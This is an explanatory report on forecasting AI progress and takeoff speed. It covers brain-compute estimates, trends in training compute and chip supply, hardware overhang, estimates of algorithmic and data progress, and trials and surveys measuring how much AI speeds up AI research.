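Before anyone could fit such trends, forecasters compared computers with brains. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, which he took to detect edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

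He also attributed AI's slow start to hardware. From 1960 to 1990, researchers mostly bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones, so a typical AI program kept running at about a million instructions a second. Chess was an exception, because its prestige attracted supercomputers, and chess programs kept improving. This is decent evidence that hardware limits how fast AI improves, but it doesn't show that anything special happens at 10¹⁴.

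The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 10¹⁹ if a simulation had to include the behaviour of every connection between neurons. He expected $1,000 to buy the lower amount of computing power around 2023.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, counted signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and each carries perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He also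 questioned Moravec's starting point, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement, and neural networks that predict its output use at least 10,000 times as many operations as Moravec allowed.

The estimates in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* are even further apart, ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS, partly because researchers disagree about how much biological detail a computer must copy. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, for example, gave 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ for three levels of detail.

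This uncertainty makes the method nearly useless for estimating dates. Chip performance per dollar now grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, so a tenfold gain takes 5.8 years. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude corresponds to 23 years of progress, and the full published range to more than 90 years.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up fairly well. According to Epoch AI, chips sold at the end of 2025 supplied about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second per dollar. For $1,000, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations a second, above Moravec's figure but less than a fiftieth of Kurzweil's. The comparison is loose because these are peak speeds, and the chips are made for data centres rather than home computers.

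A machine needs suitable software as well as fast hardware to think like a person. The Fugaku supercomputer could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody had a program that could make it think that way. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software was a separate problem. In machine learning, developers create the software by training it, which takes far more compute than running it once. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 16,000 years to do that many, whereas people learn most of what they know in a few decades.

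Moravec also underestimated how much people would spend on AI. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait until hardware with the brain's computing power cost about $1,000. But he noted himself that trained software can be copied, which is why companies will spend far more than $20 million training a single model.

### How fast compute is growing

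Forecasters now mostly track growth rates without comparing machines to the brain. Epoch AI publishes the main rates, and the figure for the length of training runs comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
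| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Length of training runs, since 2020 | 1.4 times | 2.1 years |

The figures are consistent. If companies spend 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, compute grows 5.2 times a year. Most of the growth therefore comes from increased spending.

Small errors in these rates compound over several years. The 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, or 64 to 216 times over three years. Growth in a single year can also be misleading. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

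### When one run outgrows the supply

Training compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year, and the computing power of new chips by a factor of 2.5. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's supply would double every year. A share that started at 1% would reach 64% after six years, because the run would be 5⁶ = 15,625 times as large and the supply 2.5⁶ = 244 times as large. A year later the run would need 128% of the supply, which is impossible.

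The starting share makes little difference. A run that starts at 1% reaches the limit in 6.6 years, and one that starts at 0.1% reaches it in 10. Long before then, either training compute must grow more slowly or the supply must grow faster.

Companies will face the constraint earlier, because they also need chips for work other than final training runs. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. So far, companies have eased the constraint by making runs longer. But Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomical, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. To keep the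 total compute per run growing fivefold a year after that, companies would have to increase the computing power used at any one time in each run fivefold a year, up from about 3.6-fold.

The same arithmetic applies to whole companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

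Raising the supply of compute fast enough would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. If performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year, spending must grow 2.7 times a year for compute to keep growing fourfold annually. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current annual output. That could happen only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

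### Does spare hardware make takeoff more abrupt?

A shortage of chips would slow takeoff, but a surplus could make it more abrupt. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Many such systems could then quickly follow the first. Without an overhang, the first system would be expensive to run and would stay rare for a while.

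Estimates of the brain's computing power are more useful for gauging how many copies of human-level software could run than for predicting when it will arrive. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If human-level software needed Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips could run up to 16 million copies, ignoring limits on memory. If it needed 10¹⁹, they could run up to 1,600.

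The usual reply is that heavy spending leaves little hardware idle. If the best models already need a large part of the world's hardware, there is no huge stock of unused chips for a new algorithm to suddenly exploit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in 2023 to defend moving quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects it for two main reasons. An AI that needs much of the world's compute might discover algorithms that need far less, and hardware used for training becomes free to run copies of the AI as soon as training ends.

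The reply is right about idle chips. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic took over every AI chip in the world, they would have only five to seven times as much compute as they had at the end of 2025, and at fourfold annual growth they would reach that level in about 16 months. But the reply doesn't answer the point about efficiency. An algorithm that cuts the compute needed to run a model a hundredfold creates a hundredfold overhang, even on chips that were already fully in use. Spending therefore can't rule out a sudden advance in software. If efficiency improves in many small steps, companies will absorb each gain as it comes, and no large overhang will build up.

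Policy could also create a sudden jump in available compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development during which chip production continues. The company restarts with more compute than it had before, so it passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. With supply growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a one-year pause could leave 2.5 times as much hardware available at the restart.

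*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates how much time a hardware overhang would save. It assumes that AI far beyond human level needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and that available compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year. With no spare capacity, that growth takes ln 100 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 18 years. If ten times the hardware needed for human-level AI is already in place, it takes about nine. If compute instead multiplies by 2.5 each year, it takes about 5 years without the overhang and 2.5 with it. The factor of 100 is only an assumption, but the example shows that an overhang saves more time when hardware is growing slowly.

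### What a slowdown would do to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much later METR's milestones would arrive if compute grew more slowly. In their model, a longer time horizon requires more training compute or better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. In the long run, this gives

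growth of time horizon = *e* × (1 + *s*) × growth of compute

Here *e* is the percentage rise in the horizon when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The term *s* is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more experimental compute. If both are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The researchers checked whether *e* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms hardly vary. They estimated *e* at about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The same slope fitted both families well, though the gains may shrink somewhat for the largest models.

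Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, it was seven years later than on the simple trend. More distant milestones slip further because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If compute growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was two years away still arrives on time, but one four years away takes six, and one six years away takes ten.

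The crucial assumption is that experiments are limited by compute and never by labour, whether human or AI. This rules out a software intelligence explosion. Including human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Evidence on this assumption is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured algorithmic progress may result from larger compute budgets, while *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow that progress dramatically.

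The forecast dates already look too late, for a different reason. Whitfill and colleagues started from the old seven-month doubling time instead of the recent 129 days. A working month is about 167 hours, which is at most 3.4 doublings beyond Claude Mythos Preview's horizon in spring 2026. At the recent pace, those doublings would take until mid-2027, and the 80% milestone would follow in the first half of 2028. Both would arrive before the slowdown had much effect, so the model is now more useful for horizons of a year or longer.

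### What compute can and can't show

Compute figures are most useful for early warning. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can see much of the coming supply in advance. In November 2026, the largest known site had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. This implies that the capacity of the largest site will grow about 2.2 times a year, less than half the rate of training compute. The gap could be a sign of a coming slowdown, but it isn't proof, because companies can spread a training run across several sites. Chip rental prices can also give warning. They rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

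The supply of chips also limits how many operations a developer can use to train a model, however much money it has. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips and tie up around half of OpenAI's supply for three months. OpenAI instead used less compute in the initial training stage of GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by putting more effort into reasoning.

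Anyone who had judged GPT-5 by that stage alone would have expected it to be less capable than its predecessor. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in how efficiently models used compute, even after allowing for developer and release period. Models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match models at the 90th percentile. So we can't tell from a compute figure how capable a particular model is or how it compares with people.

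Secrecy also makes the figures for the newest models the least reliable. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores, and classed GPT-4.1's training run as very large partly because the model performed better than GPT-4.5. Using such estimates to show that compute predicts performance would be circular.

The most serious weakness of measures based on computing power is that they could miss takeoff itself. If AI began to improve its own software quickly, its abilities could rise rapidly while chip sales and training runs grew at their usual pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that these measures would quickly become outdated for the leading developers.

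## Estimating progress in algorithms and data

In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, a model that cost $73 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6 times), software that uses the chips more fully (2.5 times), better learning algorithms (5 times) and better training data (8 times). The hardware and software gains make each operation cheaper, while better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for training. On these figures, that number fell by a factor of 5 × 8 = 40, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

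Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, due to better algorithms or data. Researchers often call it algorithmic progress, though it includes improvements in data.

### A line that moves left

On a chart with ability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis, models built with the same algorithms and data lie roughly on a rising straight line. Better algorithms or data move the line to the left, because each level of ability then takes less compute.

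Suppose an ability used to take 10²⁵ operations and now takes 2.5 × 10²⁴, so the line has moved left by a factor of four. A developer who still uses 10²⁵ operations gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ with the old software. The developer's effective compute is therefore 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This works neatly only if the line keeps its slope as it moves. If the line also gets steeper, large models save more compute than small ones, so the gain can't be expressed as a single number.

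Algorithmic gains like these predate language models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. The 2020 study found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which is also an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

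### Tracking the least compute for a fixed ability

The most direct method is to choose a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the requirement fell. For two models of equal ability,

yearly factor = (older model's compute ÷ newer model's compute)^(12 ÷ months between them)

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model was more capable and took about a tenth of the compute to train, which implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of at least 10^1.6, or about 40, per year.

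Estimates of annual progress can be badly wrong when they compare models released close together, because annualizing raises the compute ratio to a large power. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. As Epoch AI points out, this would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold. The difference in compute reflects the different software the two companies had at the time, rather than a month of progress.

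Applied to models from 2023 to 2025, this method gives one of the highest estimates, a factor of about 60 per year. The analysis fitted a separate line at each of twelve ability levels, and the slopes ranged from a factor of 2 per year to about 30,000. Their weighted geometric mean is 57, but their median is only 16. One critic suspected that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 had inflated the result because both used a lot of compute for their ability. Excluding them lowers the mean to 44 but leaves the median unchanged, so the median is the more robust figure.

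The two sides' forecasts were closer than these numbers suggest. The analyst expected the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic expected about a 13-fold drop.

### Fitting compute, time and ability together

The other method uses a formula to separate the effects of compute and software. Ho and colleagues, who built the scale behind the ECI, used

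capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share algorithms and data. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. This *k* was then used to calculate *b* for other models. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year.

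At fivefold growth a year, training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units of capability. Software adds 0.30, about half the total. The sum, 0.57, is necessarily close to the 0.55 units a year by which the leading models improved, because *b* is whatever compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for other inputs. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate for software.

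Such mistakes are easy to make. Llama 2 alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and software progress of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. A smaller *k* means extra compute helps less, so software accounts for more of the improvement in the formula. Allowing for statistical error, the three families together give a range of 1x to 50x a year for software progress.

The best-known estimate, 3× per year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study also led by Anson Ho. It covered hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and measured ability by loss, or how badly a model predicts text. It looked only at pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

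| Estimate | Method | Training stages | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Formula | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Formula | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Formula | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute | Mostly pre-training | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
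| Models from 2023 to 2025 | Least compute | Mostly pre-training | 16 times (median) or 57 times (average) | 2 to 30,000 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | Judgement | All | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, but the one for 2023 to 2025 is the spread between ability levels. Ho gave his best guess, with an 80% range, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

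### Why the estimates are so far apart

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so each estimate depends on the few models for which outsiders have a figure. Omitting one model can shift a whole trend line. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, but it isn't in the data for 2023 to 2025 because nobody had a good estimate of its compute. If o1 used less than Grok 3, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar level with far less compute about a week after Grok 3 came out, but no one attributes the difference to a tenfold improvement in algorithms during that week.

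Laboratories also differ in skill, which the 2024 formula does not account for. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this distorts the result. If laboratories with the best algorithms use less data, models trained on more data will look hardly better than the rest, so the formula will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate software progress. If the best laboratories use the most data instead, the formula will underestimate software progress. In simulations where the true rate was 45% a year, a moderate correlation between skill and data produced an estimate of 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

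Some evidence suggests that the 2024 figure is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent relating loss to data was about nine times as large as in the 2024 formula (0.37 versus 0.04), so the formula may overstate the growth rate ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce a threefold yearly gain to 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the experiments differ from the 2024 study in other ways. A 13% rate is also hard to reconcile with the saving on nanochat, so the real bias is probably smaller.

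Distillation makes software progress look faster than it is. To distil a model, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and was trained with 3% of the compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, though companies often don't disclose which of their models are.

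Training aimed at tests has a similar effect. It raises newer models' scores more than it improves their ordinary work, so the compute needed to reach a given score falls faster than the compute needed to be equally useful. The estimates also leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use when answering, which gives them some of their ability.

The true rate could be higher or lower because post-training is unmeasured. Post-training is everything developers do after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. Other post-training techniques have often each matched the effect of a 5- to 30-fold increase. But companies publish too little about the compute they use at this stage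 for anyone to calculate a yearly trend. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3 times a year without explaining it.

Ho raised his best guess to a tenfold improvement per year, partly to include post-training. The evidence supports a severalfold improvement per year much better than any particular number.

### Compute growth in disguise

The algorithms of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look a million times different, though software progress of ten times a year would compound to a million-fold gain over the six years between them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates where the measured gains came from, starting with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

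The researchers trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) with 3.6 million adjustable values. They replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the values, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.9, while newer schedules for the size of those adjustments reduced it by less than 5%. The gains also didn't multiply. Four improvements together reduced compute by a factor of only 1.3, rather than the 3.4 expected from multiplying their separate gains. This is a good reason not to multiply the savings that developers report for separate inventions.

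The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew about fourfold as compute increased about thirtyfold.

Compute growth can look like software progress. If developers switched from LSTMs to transformers once and after that only trained bigger models, each new model would beat the best LSTM by a wider margin. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline would then record rapid software progress every year. The researchers calculated this effect for mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. They assumed that these models have a constant twofold efficiency advantage over ordinary transformers, yet their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when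 measured against LSTMs.

Chinchilla scaling, a correction made in 2022, also becomes more valuable with size. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used, and the waste grew with each bigger training run. The researchers extrapolate a total gain of 21,400 times from 2017 to 2025. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 91% of that gain, counted in orders of magnitude.

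Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the efficiency gain would have been 155-fold, or 1.9 times a year instead of 3.5. Most of that gain would still have come from the switch to transformers. The share that depends on scale may be larger, because other studies estimate that a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed at large scales by a factor of 7 to 20 rather than 2.

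The weak point is that the researchers extrapolated the LSTM trend to about 10²³ operations from experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷. A revised version of the paper lowers the total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930 times to 3,360 times. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. The researchers may also have underrated LSTMs, since far fewer people have worked out how to train large ones well. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction still account for most of the gain in every version, so that finding is much more reliable than the totals.

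If the finding is right, multiplying compute by an independent software factor is a mistake. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise ability only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, software progress would slow when compute growth slowed, and a legal limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than it would if software kept improving threefold a year.

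Forethought adds that larger training runs may make new ideas easier to find, because an improvement that is barely visible in a small model can be obvious in a large one. Past progress at small scales is therefore an uncertain guide to how much progress researchers could make later with far more compute, even if that compute then stops growing.

### Better data

Dependence on scale can't explain all of the progress, since, as Ho points out, models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more natural explanation for that period. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the best-known case for this explanation. Developers used to train models on text scraped from the web with little checking. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts to write examples. Surge AI, which supplies such data,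 had revenue of over $1 billion.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test using one public model design and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The researchers trained models on different combinations of design and data, with up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for the same change in model design.

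The two savings overlapped. Multiplied together, they would have made a gain of 44 times, but the combined gain was about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. That is only half the yearly rate in the 2024 study. The experimenters say their figure could be low because they used small models, didn't test text written by other models, and chose just one representative model design and text collection for each year.

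The choice of benchmark also matters. Models trained on a collection called the Pile did worse than those trained on the much smaller 2019 collection, probably because the Pile contains computer code, patents and legal opinions, which are little help with general-knowledge questions in English. The models trained on the Pile might have done better on a coding test.

Data quality may matter less for the largest models because they have enough capacity to absorb bad text and still learn from the rest. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scales but became less useful as compute increased, until it was best not to filter at all. The experiment may also undervalue new model designs, many of which were useful because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear in a small model.

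So the test is good evidence that data mattered more than design in small-scale pre-training, but weaker evidence about frontier models. Millidge himself thought algorithms were contributing more by 2025 than they had from 2022 to 2024, mainly because reinforcement learning had started to work well. Ho thinks data and scale-dependent inventions were both important, but isn't sure that together they account for all the measured progress.

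The two explanations have different implications for takeoff. If progress came mainly from scale-dependent inventions, it needs ever more compute to continue, but if it came from data, it could continue on the same chips as long as developers keep finding or making better data. Most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only a limited amount by selecting from it again. It is still unclear how well text written by models can replace those pages.

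### How to report the figure

Anyone reporting software progress should specify whether they mean catch-up or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the increase in the best ability that developers can get from a given amount of compute. If a company reaches a new ability with 10²⁷ operations, and the compute needed to repeat it falls 16-fold each year, a rival could match it with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two. But much of that reduction may come from training on the first company's outputs, which does not help the first company advance further.

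Catch-up rates therefore help predict how quickly an ability will spread, while frontier rates help predict takeoff. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing what old software would have achieved with today's compute, and nobody trains models that way at full scale. Of the estimates in the table, the 16-fold and 57-fold yearly gains are catch-up rates. The best guide to the frontier is the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from leading models after excluding distilled ones.

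The report should also name the training stages it covers, because a rate of 3 times a year for pre-training is consistent with a rate of 10 times a year for all training. Neither rate should be mixed with estimates of the cost of running a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts a figure of about 3 times a year for that cost but attributes most of it to distilling large models into small ones.

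The same essay warns against counting a gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut utilization from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore utilization to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but a forecaster who calculates compute from the number of chips and 60% utilization has already counted it.

The range of Ho's estimate matters more than its central figure because the uncertainty compounds. Over three years, his best guess of 10 times a year gives a factor of 1,000, while the ends of his range, 2 and 50 times a year, give 8 and 125,000. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so effective compute would grow 50-fold a year at his central figure, 10-fold at the low end and 250-fold at the high end.

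Finally, the figure should come with an assumption about compute. All the estimates in the table come from years when training runs were growing quickly, so they suit forecasts in which that growth continues. For forecasts in which training runs stop growing, the evidence from fixed amounts of compute suggests that pre-training improves by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 a year. Nobody has a comparable figure for post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains.

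## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Existing estimates of software progress come from years when people did nearly all the research, so they could be far too low for a period when AI does enough of that work. In some economic models, automating AI research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Such a takeoff would begin with faster research, so a measured rise in the pace of research is its most direct early sign.

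That sign can appear well before AI works alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point, but it is handing a growing share of development to AI and says this makes its work faster. Forecasters need to measure how much faster the work gets, and on which tasks.

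### Four kinds of speed-up

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. Four hours of coding now take one, so the whole day's work takes five hours. The researcher gets 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as much done, not four times as much.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a simple model for this:

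pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute stays the same, 1.6 times as much labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.6^0.55 = 1.3. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster researchers don't directly affect how much compute companies use. If software accounts for half of all progress, as Ho and colleagues' figures suggest, models improve 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 = 1.15 times as fast.

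| Quantity | What it measures | Speed-up in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a task | Hours to do the same piece of work | 4 times |
| Output per researcher | Useful work per person per day | 1.6 times |
| Pace of research | Yearly software progress | 1.3 times |
| Pace of capability | Yearly rise in what models can do | 1.15 times |

The exponents are rough guesses, and a different mix of work would change every row below the first. But the numbers usually get smaller further down the table, and people who quote an "AI speed-up" often don't say which row they mean. Takeoff speed depends on the last row, the research speed-up, which is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress over what it would have been without it. Trials, surveys and code counts all measure quantities from higher rows.

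### Randomised trials

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (restated in METR, 2026). This is a speed-up factor of 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84, where a value below 1 means a slowdown. Yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers used tools from early 2025, and some had little experience with them. The gap between how fast they thought they worked and how fast they actually worked matters more, because it is a reason to distrust every later survey.

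METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and ran into a selection problem. Developers who gain a lot from AI don't want to risk having to work without it, so they don't sign up or they hold back the tasks it would help with most. Suppose two tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts the first to 20 minutes but doesn't help with the second. With AI, the pair gets done 1.5 times as fast, but if developers submit only the second kind of task, the trial will find no speed-up.

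The follow-up had two other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task has recorded three hours of work for one hour of their time. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it called the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

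One way around the problem is to compare a newer AI model with an older one, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

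This design can keep working as models improve, since each new model only has to be compared with its predecessor. If the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 on the same task, it would be 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. But the pilot covered only one engineering job, with a score that can be measured with a clock. It belongs in the first row of the table, and its result can't show how much AI helps a researcher decide what to work on.

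METR has also estimated the speedup without running a trial. One of its researchers used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff spent. METR (2026) reports a time-savings factor between about 1.5 and 13. The method requires few resources, but it counts the full manual time for tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

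### Asking the staff

Surveys can at least cover the value of work as well as its speed. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied their speed by a median of 3, but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The difference makes sense if much of the extra work is less useful than what they did before. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

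A trend like that would be informative even if everyone exaggerated, as long as they exaggerated by the same factor each year, but there is no particular reason to expect this. People also gave the 2025 and 2026 figures in the same sitting, so the rise may partly reflect their beliefs about AI progress in general. METR itself gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers.

Anthropic's staff have reported much bigger gains. In a company survey in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output. By October, estimates in informal emoji polls on Slack averaged about 12 times for the best internal model.

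Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that the first of these numbers, a fourfold increase in labour, would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The essay's guess for the actual labour increase was only about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for engineering alone. It suggests that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail gave estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4.

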